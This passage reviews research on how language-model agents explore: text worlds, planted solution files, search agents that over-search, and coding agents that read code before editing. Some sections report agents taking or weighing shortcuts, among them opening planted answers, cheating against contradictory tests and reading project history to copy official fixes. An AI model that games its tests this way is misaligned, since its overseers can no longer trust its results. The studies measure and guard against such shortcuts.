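EAPO also guards against a problem like the one Norman and Clune described. It compares an action only with others that agents took on the same screen after the same number of earlier visits. Without this rule, training compares a first, exploratory action with the successful action it later makes possible, and the exploratory one looks worse. When Hua and colleagues removed the rule, exploration increased early in training and then collapsed, and success fell with it.

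Hua and colleagues conclude that EAPO agents learn to explore only when necessary, because the amount of exploration rises during training and then levels off. But an agent that learned to explore by the same amount everywhere could produce the same curve. They also report that agents trained on phone apps could handle desktop programs without further training. This is a bigger change of task than going from heating to cooling, although on both phones and desktops an agent can open a menu, look at its contents and go back.

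## Language agents given no task, or shown something unexpected

All these language models had a task, so even their skilful exploration could have been only a means of completing it. To test whether an agent explores for other reasons, researchers can remove the task and see whether it still investigates. They can also place something surprising and useful where the agent will come across it while working on a task, and see how it responds.

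### A hundred steps to look around

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues put language models into three text worlds without giving them a task. The worlds were ALFWorld, a household simulation; ScienceWorld, a house and yard with scientific instruments; and TextCraft, a game of gathering materials and crafting objects from them. Each model could take up to 100 steps and could stop at any point.

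The researchers measured exploration by checkpoint coverage. A program extracts a list of checkpoints from the game's internal records, including places to visit, objects to examine and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. Coverage is the share of them that the agent discovers:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{checkpoints discovered}}{\text{all checkpoints}}$$

The program checks this by matching text in the game's replies, so nobody has to judge what the agent has understood. But every checkpoint counts equally, no matter how little it would help with any particular task.

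Each model also wrote a summary of what it had found. Ye and colleagues gave these summaries to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success on tasks changed. The table shows averages over the three worlds.

| Explorer | Steps taken | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's task success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50 | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 9 | 12.6% | −1.2 |
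| Qwen3-4B | 43 | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 31 | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning on tasks lowered the coverage of both Qwen models. For Qwen2.5-7B, most of the drop probably came from stopping early, since after training it took about a fifth as many steps as before but still found more than half as many checkpoints. Qwen3-4B, however, took more steps in ALFWorld after training than before and covered slightly less.

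In one ALFWorld bedroom, a task-trained model stopped exploring on the first step, with zero coverage. It then produced a generic description of a household, in which it wrote that it needed to explore.

If training on task reward had given these models a drive to seek information, they should have used more of their free steps. Instead they stopped at once, as we'd expect from models that had learned to act only when there was a task to complete. But they also ignored the prompt's instruction to explore. Training on a single kind of prompt can make a model worse at following others, and if that lowered coverage here, the low coverage is only weak evidence about exploration.

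The same prompt describes the model as a curious agent whose goal is to understand its environment fully, suggests things to try, and warns against skipping anything that seems obvious. Because the prompt made exploring the task, the high scores, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 89.5%, show that these models can explore thoroughly when asked, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

Newer models can explore with much less guidance. Chollet (2026) introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that players must learn without instructions, discovering the goal by acting. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by December, though only with a special test setup. The setup also mattered for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did far better once it could keep its earlier reasoning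 and condense its long history (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). These games still have goals, so they too test ability.

### Rewarding coverage directly

Ye and colleagues next used coverage as a reward. In their main method, the model made one exploration attempt for every five task attempts. The table gives average task success in the three worlds, with and without a chance to explore first.

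| Model | Training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.9% | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Coverage only | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Coverage only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

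Rewarding Qwen3-4B only for coverage doubled its success on tasks, though some of that gain may come from learning which commands the worlds accept. Training on both coverage and tasks gave the best results, even though it left less practice on the tasks. In ALFWorld, the combined training also produced a better explorer than task training alone at every step limit.

The training also changed how models behaved when they went straight to a task. Among failed attempts, the rate of information-seeking was 1.0% after training on tasks alone and 7.5% after training on both tasks and exploration. The rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%. So the habit carried over from exploring to doing chores, at least in worlds the model had practised in.

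Coverage used this way is an exploration bonus. One likely reason task reward wasn't enough is that the training worlds shared most of their rules. A model can store unchanging rules in its weights, and then gains little by looking for them in each new room. After training on task reward alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 94.4% of ALFWorld tasks. Its success fell substantially when Ye and colleagues moved objects, changed what the agent had to do before using them, or added distractors. The model trained on both task reward and coverage held up better.

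### Told to do what they want

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) came closer to removing the task. It ran six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, three times each, with a prompt stating that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the model left itself a note to read in the next.

In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm based on ant colonies. In another four, it ran experiments on itself. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly predicted its first action in the next cycle. In the remaining seven runs, the model philosophised about its own nature.

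This apparent curiosity may come from the prompt, which described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. The models also had very little to find out, because they could only store notes and message a human operator, who was their only source of new information. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, and o3 sent 0.7.

In every run, GPT-5 and o3 chose projects and Claude Opus 4.1 philosophised. Szeider attributes such patterns to training data and model design. The models were also sampled with little randomness, which would make repeated runs alike.

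### The answer in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task and planted its complete solution where the agents were likely to see it. They used three sets of tasks: Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs), SWE-Bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software) and AppWorld (everyday errands in simulated apps).

In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, the solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was available through a command that, according to the help text, "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers recorded whether the agent came across the solution and whether it then did anything with it, such as opening the file or calling the command.

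| Tasks | Model | Saw the solution | Opened or used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 79.7% | 50.3% |
| SWE-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| SWE-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% |
| SWE-Bench | Command A, fine-tuned | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% |
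| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Command A, fine-tuned | 90.8% | 6.3% |

Judged by reward, ignoring a planted solution file is clearly a mistake, because opening the file takes one command. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b solved 44.5% of tasks with no planted solution, 55.9% with one, and 81.7% when the prompt told it to find the file and run it.

Engländer and colleagues say that these agents lack environmental curiosity, which they define as the ability to recognise and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. The agents often failed to investigate even extremely useful information, which suggests that they had no strong general drive to seek it, unless something was holding them back. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, use a different standard for curiosity and argue that current language agents explore without being curious.

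### What makes an agent look

Engländer and colleagues found that giving agents a dedicated file editor as well as the command line made them less likely to look around. On SWE-Bench, the editor lowered gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 17.4% to 11.3% in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. The researchers suspect that agents with an editor start editing out of habit, when they would otherwise have had to look around first. The editor generally helped agents solve the tasks, even though they looked around less.

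More reasoning, by contrast, increased use of the solution on Terminal-Bench. gpt-oss-120b used it in 11.1% of runs at the low reasoning setting, 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. Part of the rise came from the model seeing the solution more often, but it also became more likely to use the solution when it saw it, from about 18% of the time to 46%. In AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting.

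The prompt also affected how often agents used the solution. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used it in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs. This rose to 29.3% when the prompt told it to explore first, and to 37.1% when the prompt told it to investigate every file it discovered. The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from agents given this last prompt, which means many of them disobeyed an instruction when they failed to use the solution. Agents given this prompt also did best on the original tasks, solving 44.5% compared with 40.0% under the basic prompt.

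To study the effect of training, the researchers fine-tuned one version of Command A to copy successful runs on a broad range of command-line tasks, and another to copy successful runs on AppWorld only. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version solved more tasks on a single attempt (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). Over ten attempts at each task, the narrowly trained version used the planted solution at least once in 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the broadly trained version, and it no longer solved more tasks.

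Engländer and colleagues conclude that narrow training suppresses environmental curiosity. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they compare two fine-tuned models with each other and not with Command A before fine-tuning. Training on the same kind of task can also help. On SWE-Bench, the model trained on software bugs used the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the model trained on command-line tasks.

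The runs that the agents were trained to copy may be part of the problem. For each training task, the researchers kept only the shortest of up to five successful attempts, which favours runs without detours. They also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents notice more, including one in which files vanished and came back partway through a task. None made agents use the solution more often.

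### Ignoring an answer or declining to cheat

A model might also leave a planted solution alone because using it looks like cheating. Developers often try to train models not to take such shortcuts, and using a file called solution.sh during a test is an obvious one. The prompts for all three sets of tasks also said that the agent must complete the task "all by yourself". The rest of that sentence is about not asking the user for help, but a cautious model could think it rules out using the planted solution too.

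Engländer and colleagues also considered whether agents suspected a trap. They used GLM-4.7 to review what gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 wrote in the three turns after each sighting of the solution, in runs where the agent never used it. The review found no case in which an agent called the solution a trap, and agents said they would rather solve the task their own way in at most 4.9% of cases. In more than 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent didn't mention the solution.

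Other results from Terminal-Bench also count against the explanation that agents ignore the solution to avoid cheating. When the solution was in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b opened it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as solution.sh. An agent that was avoiding cheating would have no reason to avoid a README file, especially when told to read everything. In another test, the agent was told to be curious and not to assume that its instructions described the only or best approach. This comes close to giving permission, but it raised use of the solution by less than one percentage point compared with the plain instruction to explore.

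The study can't rule out that agents left solutions unused because they thought using them would be wrong. The judge had no category for this reason, so it would have had to label such cases as suspicion, a preference for the agent's own approach, or mere acknowledgement. On Terminal-Bench, 44.6% of the cases where gpt-oss-120b saw the solution but didn't use it were labelled mere acknowledgement, meaning the agent mentioned the solution and moved on. A model may also have learned to avoid shortcuts without writing down why. The explanation is most plausible for AppWorld, where the command openly offered the answer and no instruction told the agent to investigate everything it found.

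The researchers also sent the agent a message when it first saw the file, asking whether anything it had observed could be relevant to the task. Its use of the file rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. This result fits both explanations, since the message may have drawn the agent's attention to the file or sounded like permission to open it.

Engländer and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 as well as the models in the table, but none of the leading closed models. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that many later models, including GLM-5.3, searched for an existing solution when a coding task was hard, while Claude Opus 4.8 essentially did not. The models that searched could still miss a planted file, because an agent can be good at searching for something it has thought of but poor at noticing something it wasn't looking for.

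Some newer models do hold back and are open about it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes coding tasks in which a test contradicted what the program was supposed to do, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and told the user about the contradictory test in 238 of them. If Engländer and colleagues' agents had held back on principle in the same way, more of them should have mentioned it. But these are different models, and a user would want to know about a contradictory test.

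*AgentPerturb* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered an agent's instructions, context or tool results. The researchers examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after such a change but had succeeded without it. In 27 of these runs the model never remarked that anything might be wrong, and its most common response was to accept a corrupted value and carry on. This supports the view that agents often fail to notice the unexpected, but the sample includes only failures, so it leaves out any run in which the model spotted the problem and recovered.

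## Search agents and the decision to stop searching

The agents that ignored planted solutions investigated too little. Language models that answer questions with a search engine can also make the opposite mistake, called over-search, where they keep searching after they have enough information to answer. Like the agents that poked blocks, they have to decide for themselves when to stop.

### Learning to search from right answers

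*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions. While reasoning, the model can write a query between two special markers. A program runs the query and adds the results to the model's context, and the model continues until it answers or reaches a limit on its actions. The instructions in the prompt allow the model to search any number of times if it lacks some knowledge.

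The reward depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference answer, so searching itself is neither rewarded nor penalized. The prompt explained the search tool, but Jin and colleagues avoided instructions that would force the model to search, so that they could see what training produced. Training taught the model to use the tool well. On seven sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter model did 41% better, in relative terms, than methods that supply retrieved text without this training.

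*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar agent on the live web, where a page may be irrelevant or out of date. The reward measured how many words the answer shared with the reference, and badly formatted output lost a point. Zheng and colleagues write that, without being programmed to do so, the agent made plans, checked answers against several sources, changed direction when a line of research failed, and reported when it could not find a definite answer.

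These observations are qualitative, and the reward may not explain all of them. Admitting failure earns almost nothing under this reward, because the reply shares few words with the reference answer, so the agent probably learned that habit in earlier training. Cross-checking is easier to explain by the reward, since a second source can correct a mistake in the first. In one example, the agent found the right answer with its first tool call and then kept searching to verify it. Whether this was sensible caution or over-search depends on how much the agent could trust the first result.

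### How free searches become a default

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how searching changes during training. When only the final answer was rewarded, the share of attempts without any search fell to nearly zero by step 50. The share of searches made after the model already had enough evidence rose throughout training, to about half.

Meanwhile, the model's need to search was shrinking. It could answer 12.7% of questions without searching at step 100, and 24.3% at step 300.

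The reward explains most of this. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right from memory, and a search would raise that to 91%. If there is no penalty for searching, the model should search. If each search subtracts 0.05 points from the reward, it should answer from memory. Without a penalty, even a useless search leaves the reward unchanged, so training doesn't discourage it. Searching every time also spares the model from judging whether it already knows the answer, which it would sometimes get wrong.

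Models trained without a penalty for searching can still differ in how often they search. Tang and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models that had been rewarded only for their answers. Search-R1 averaged 1.25 searches per question, while their own model averaged 2.94.

### Why a flat penalty failed

One way to discourage searching is to deduct points for it. When Tang and colleagues applied a fixed penalty, the model searched much less, but it was less accurate than the model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. They conclude that the model had stopped making searches it needed.

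The training method can explain this. It compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt at a hard question fails and failed attempts are still penalized for searching, the attempt with the fewest searches scores highest, and training reinforces giving up. The model then gets less practice at using search results, which makes searching even less valuable. Norman and Clune's agents had a similar problem.

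Tang and colleagues' own method, SAAS, penalises only searches that look unnecessary for the current model. For each question, the model makes four attempts with search disabled and four with search enabled. A fully correct attempt with $N$ searches earns:

$$R=1-0.05\max(0,N-N_0)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of searches allowed without penalty, which depends on the results of the eight attempts:

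- If at least two of the attempts without search are right, $N_0$ is 0.
- If none of them is right but at least one attempt with search is, $N_0$ is the smallest number of searches in any correct attempt.
- In all other cases, there is no penalty.

The penalty applies only to fully correct attempts, so the model can't gain by giving up sooner on a question it gets wrong. It also starts only after training on answers alone has stopped improving the model. For the smallest model, skipping that first stage lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%.

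The table compares SAAS with training on answers alone. The last column covers questions that the model could answer from memory.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched although it knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Answers only | 46.5% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 60.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answers only | 50.2% | 2.94 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |
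| Qwen3-4B | Answers only | 53.6% | 2.21 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | SAAS | 52.8% | 1.25 | 47.5% |

The number of searches fell by 43% to 67%, and accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points. On average, each eliminated search had added less than one point of accuracy.

SAAS lowered accuracy in some cases, though the losses are not visible in the averages and Tang and colleagues say that it maintains accuracy. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one page, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%. On the simpler TriviaQA, it barely changed. So SAAS also removed some useful searches, while the models still made many that they didn't need.

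### Answering too soon

Similar agents also stop too early. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench to examine each step of an agent's search. They analysed 28,493 attempts at questions from seven collections, leaving out questions that agents could answer without searching. A language model judged whether the search results at each step were clear and sufficient. Shao and colleagues report that agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had clear and sufficient evidence in 76.5% of attempts.

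That figure needs caution, because the paper elsewhere gives 35.3% for attempts in which these agents answered without ever having good evidence. The two figures should be nearly the same, since an attempt ends when the agent answers. The lower one comes with a breakdown by agent:

| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but never answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before search training | 63.1% | 3.0% |
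| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

In these results, reinforcement learning made agents answer prematurely less often but fail to answer more often. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence, and 8.4% of the time when they answered prematurely, with no supporting evidence.

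Shao and colleagues also found over-search. When asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother*, a ReSearch agent retrieved a page naming Jack Dee as the winner. It then decided it still had to clarify which series the question referred to, and searched again before giving the right answer.

Searching too much and answering too soon can both come from one stopping rule that depends too little on the evidence found. Suppose half of all questions need one search and half need four, and an agent always makes three. A third of its searches come after it has enough evidence, yet it answers half the questions too soon. An agent can also answer without good evidence after a long search that found nothing, so such an answer doesn't always mean that the agent should have searched more.

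### Querying a source that has stopped working

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tested whether agents act on their own judgment of what they find. Each HotpotQA question came with ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, including its answer. To make the search tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions. In some runs the tool failed throughout, in others it recovered after one to three results or broke down partway, and in the rest it always worked. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always giving up early or by never giving up.

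After each result, the researchers asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether that result was useful, so the question couldn't influence what the agent did next. The agents called a failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but most kept searching. Qwen3-8B judged five results in a row useless on 292 questions and then answered only one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five in a row useless on 284 questions and used up all its actions on 282 of them. When forced to answer after the fifth useless result, it was right on 114.

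Simply checking whether agents stop after long runs of useless results would be misleading. If a tool fails from the start, the run gets longer with every step, so an agent that always stops at the sixth step would seem to be responding to it. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step:

$$\Delta=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{all results useless})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

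These are the agent's own judgments. An agent that stops because useless results are piling up has a positive Δ, and one that stops at a set time has a Δ of zero. A negative Δ can be reasonable, because an agent that has already found something useful may have good reason to answer. In a second analysis that accounted for this, another useless result still didn't make the 7–8-billion-parameter models more likely to stop.

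The original prompt didn't mention the limit on actions or say that a missing answer counted as wrong, so it might have been reasonable for the agents to keep searching. The researchers therefore told the agents both things. In another condition, they also deducted 0.05 points per call, with a right answer worth 1 point. In a third, the program running the agent forced it to answer after five useless results in a row. The table gives the average success rate, with Δ in brackets.

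| Model | Original prompt | Told the limit | Told the limit and price | Forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% (−0.11) | 32.8% (−0.18) | 32.6% (−0.18) | 23.7% (+0.33) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3% (−0.02) | 31.2% (−0.10) | 31.7% (−0.17) | 32.8% (+0.37) |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% (−0.06) | 46.4% (−0.20) | 45.8% (−0.19) | 47.4% (+0.33) |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% (−0.07) | 58.1% (0.00) | 57.5% (+0.09) | 57.2% (+0.33) |

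Knowing the action limit improved the models' success, mostly because the smaller models used their last action to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, those models typically waited until the sixteenth action to answer. Adding the price made almost no difference to them. Only Qwen3-32B began to base its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more strongly. With the price in its prompt, it answered 98.5% of questions when the tool never worked, and its average success rose from 51.8% to 66.3%. Some of that gain may come from better handling of badly formatted actions in the newer runs. The price made the model stop sooner, but its decision to stop depended little on how many times in a row the tool had failed.

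When the search tool never worked, Search-R1 made both mistakes. It answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it ran out of actions on 45%. Its own judgments of the search results are hard to rely on, because it also called 89% of genuine results useless. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

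### Teaching a model when it knows enough

When the surrounding program forces an agent to answer, the program decides when the search ends. *SeekerGym* (2026) describes a related approach that statistically corrects a model's rough estimate of how much it has found, so that the estimate can be used to decide when to stop.

*CaRT* (2025) describes a way to train models to decide when to stop. The training data contain pairs of investigations in which a small difference means the model should stop in one and continue in the other. The model also learns to explain its choice. This method improved both efficiency and success in medical diagnosis and mathematics, compared with other kinds of fine-tuning.

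Without the pairs, a model can learn to stop based on the number of turns instead of whether it has found the decisive fact. Turn count can't distinguish two equally long investigations when only one contains that fact. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for writing software documentation, cites CaRT as evidence that models may rely on turn count in this way.

### An appetite or an uncharged habit

These results are better explained by a habit that training never penalised than by a drive to seek information. Zhang and colleagues' agents kept querying a tool after calling its results useless, so the extra queries no longer gave them information. Search-R1 also tends to answer some questions after only one or two searches, which fits poorly with a strong drive to seek information.

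Agents behaved differently if gathering information had reduced their reward during training. The block agents learned when to answer, and Wu and colleagues' outcome-rewarded transformer made slightly fewer tool calls than the best policy. The drop in searches under SAAS is weaker evidence of the same effect, because a penalty during training could remove an appetite for information as well as a habit of searching.

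To distinguish a habit of searching from an appetite for information, an experimenter could take an agent trained with free searches, keep its weights fixed, and give it questions whose answers are already in the prompt. The agent could answer, reopen a page it has already read, or open an unread page on an unrelated subject. Neither page would help, and the experimenter could check whether the agent knew this by asking it on a copy of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did. An agent with an appetite for information should prefer the unread page, even when it has to open pages with a tool it never used in training, while an agent with only a habit of searching should have no consistent preference between the pages.

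The experimenter could then charge for opening pages. Several of Zhang and colleagues' models largely ignored a price in the prompt, so the agent would first need training on other tasks where stated prices vary and reduce its reward. After that, an agent that opens pages only out of habit from free searches should stop when there is a price, whereas an agent with a real appetite should still give up some reward to open the unread page.

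## Coding agents and what they read before they edit

A coding agent, a language model that repairs or extends software, has to decide when to stop reading the code and start changing it, just as a search agent has to decide when to stop searching and answer. Its training reward usually depends on whether the finished program passes its tests, and it gets no reward for reading.

### From a bug report to a fix

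The agent starts with a written description of the problem and a copy of a software project, called a repository. A typical run has seven steps, although agents often skip or repeat some.

| Step | What the agent does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| List files | Looks at the folders | How the project is organised |
| Search | Looks for a name or an error message | Where the relevant code might be |
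| Read | Opens a file | How the code works |
| Reproduce | Runs a short script that should trigger the fault | Whether and how the fault occurs |
| Edit | Changes the code | Little until it checks the result |
| Test | Runs the script and the project's tests | Whether the change works |
| Submit | Ends the run | Nothing |

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, describe two attempts to fix a number-formatting function in the web framework Django that lost precision. The correct fix changes one line. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the fault, made one edit, ran several checks and submitted a working fix. GPT-4 also found the right file, but it edited the code many times, made 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The attempts took 37 and 36 actions, so the length of a run is a poor measure of how much the agent found out.

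### Twice as many files before the first edit

*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on 2,699 programming tasks. Each attempt earned 1 if the final code passed tests that the agent couldn't see and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the agent explored. *CodeScout* (2026), by contrast, describes agents trained specifically to find the relevant code. The Qwen3.5 model worked through existing agent programs, which supply the prompts and tools, and the researchers didn't change how these programs work. New instructions therefore can't explain the changes in behaviour, although training may have taught the model to follow the existing instructions more closely.

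For one of these programs, OpenHands, they compared 420 attempts from each end of the training run.

| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Reread a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Ran the project's tests | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduced the fault before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solved the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

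The model's best score on SWE-bench Verified was 70.4%, up from 64.0% before training. The share of attempts that edited the wrong file fell from 6.4% to 3.0%, as we'd expect if the extra reading helped the agent find the fault.

But the agent also did more of almost everything, as the average run grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1. Viewing files made up about a third of tool calls at both the start and the end of training, so most of the extra reading seems to come from longer runs rather than a shift towards reading.

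Rereading became nearly universal, which suggests a routine more than a judgment about which edits need checking. Little in training discouraged it, as with the search agents' unpenalized searches. The agent still rarely reproduced the fault, which is the step most like an experiment. A general tendency to seek information should arguably have made this step more common, though the agent may have got the same information from tests it ran later.

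Each agent program had only one training run, so chance may explain some of these differences. With Claude Code as the agent program, the model's output per run grew by about a quarter, while with OpenHands it more than doubled. The gains in score were similar, at 5.8 and 6.4 points, so a gain of this size doesn't require doubling the output.

### Whether more reading solves more tasks

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a better test. They trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 with the same kind of pass-or-fail reward and counted how many times it read or searched before its first edit. The average rose from 27.2 to 40.1 on the training tasks, and it also rose on three benchmarks not used in training.

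| Benchmark | Reads and searches before the first edit | Turns per run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing software) | 23.1 → 35.5 | 37.3 → 50.1 |
| ProgramBench (building whole programs) | 55.7 → 83.6 | 155.1 → 122.8 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 11.9 → 16.8 | 59.2 → 69.5 |

The agent explored more on ProgramBench even though its runs got shorter, so longer runs can't explain the increase there. This exploration habit also carried over to different kinds of software work, though all of them involve files and commands.

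Scores rose on all three benchmarks, but this doesn't show that the extra reading was responsible. Ye and colleagues therefore compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts with more exploration succeeded only 0.7 points more often, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.9 to 3.7. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 points more often, with an interval that excluded zero. Reading may still help more than this comparison suggests, because an agent confused by a task is likely to read more and is more likely to fail.

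Reading before editing looks more useful when different agents are compared. Mehtiyev and Assunção analysed 9,374 attempts by 19 agents at the same 500 tasks, and found that agents which gathered context before editing succeeded more often. Stronger models may simply be more likely both to gather context first and to succeed. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that this habit depended on the agent and did not adapt to the task, whereas an agent that weighed the value of each further look should read more when the fault is harder to find.

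Training greatly reduced the share of actions that one coding agent spent on reading. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen3 model to repair LinkedIn software that failed to build. The original model usually looked for files, read them, wrote a change and tried a build. After training, 71% of its tool calls were builds and 14% were dependency upgrades, which left at most 15% for everything else, including reading. Its success rate on new problems rose from 17% to 24%.

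Reading was less useful here because the prompt already contained the error and a suggested fix, and 81% of the errors involved outside packages. Under rewards for results, then, reading increased when the agent had to find the fault and decreased when the prompt supplied that information. Reading would change like this if it were a skill, whereas a strong drive to read should have persisted more. The comparison is confounded, however, because the model had also learned from examples of successful repairs before reinforcement learning.

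### When further steps reduce the reward

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, penalised long runs. An attempt with $n$ steps, where $n$ is at least 10, earned:

$$R=\text{tests passed (1 or 0)}-\frac{n-10}{T_{\max}-10}$$

Here $T_{\max}$ is the maximum number of steps, which the researchers raised from 40 to 80 for the second stage of training. Runs then became considerably longer despite the penalty.

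An agent that only maximizes reward could also have taken more steps, because raising the limit reduced the penalty for each further step from 1/30 of a point to 1/70, and the second stage used harder problems. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent gave up reward for information. It also doesn't show how much more the agent read, because the researchers counted steps of every kind.

Coding agents can also keep checking their work after they have finished, much as search agents over-search. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that about a fifth of attempts early in reinforcement learning ran out of time, turns or tokens. In 24.3% of those attempts, the code already solved the problem, but the agent kept writing and running tests. They attribute this to a lack of confidence. They then submitted such work automatically for half the usual reward, and told the agent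 after each turn how many turns it had left.

### What instructions change without training

Many repositories now include a file called AGENTS.md, which contains a description of the project and instructions for coding agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents with and without such files on 300 established tasks and 138 new ones. Language models wrote some of the files, and the projects' developers wrote others.

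The agents searched, read and tested more with either kind of file. Their average number of steps rose by 2% to 16%, depending on the agent and the tasks. Files written by language models made runs over 20% more expensive on average. Neither kind significantly changed the share of tasks solved compared with no file.

The agents followed the instructions. They used a package tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. But the files' descriptions of the project didn't help them reach the relevant code sooner. GPT-5.1 mini took longer to get there, partly because it looked for the instruction files and read them, sometimes repeatedly. Their text was already in its context, though the model may not have detected this.

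Changing the settings can have a much larger effect. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that raising the reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased exploration and reading from 14.4 to 27.1 actions per run, while formal test runs barely changed. This is close to the doubling in LEGO-RL, though the two studies count different things. A model can therefore explore and read almost twice as much without a change to its weights, which makes it harder to treat such an increase as a sign of a new drive.

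### Reading beyond the task

Coding agents also sometimes read a project's history of past changes, which can reveal the official fix. Du and colleagues recorded this at rates between 4.6% and 20.5% before they added safeguards. They classed it as exploiting a shortcut and hid the history while the agent worked. Song and colleagues blocked the commands that display the history.

An agent that reads a project's history may be looking for the answer, or it may be gathering context, as programmers often do to learn why code was written a certain way. It is hard to tell which from a log of the files the agent opened. What the agent does next is better evidence, especially if it copies an old fix without examining the fault. Training on projects whose history never contains the answer would also help, because the agent should then read history less often just to find the answer.

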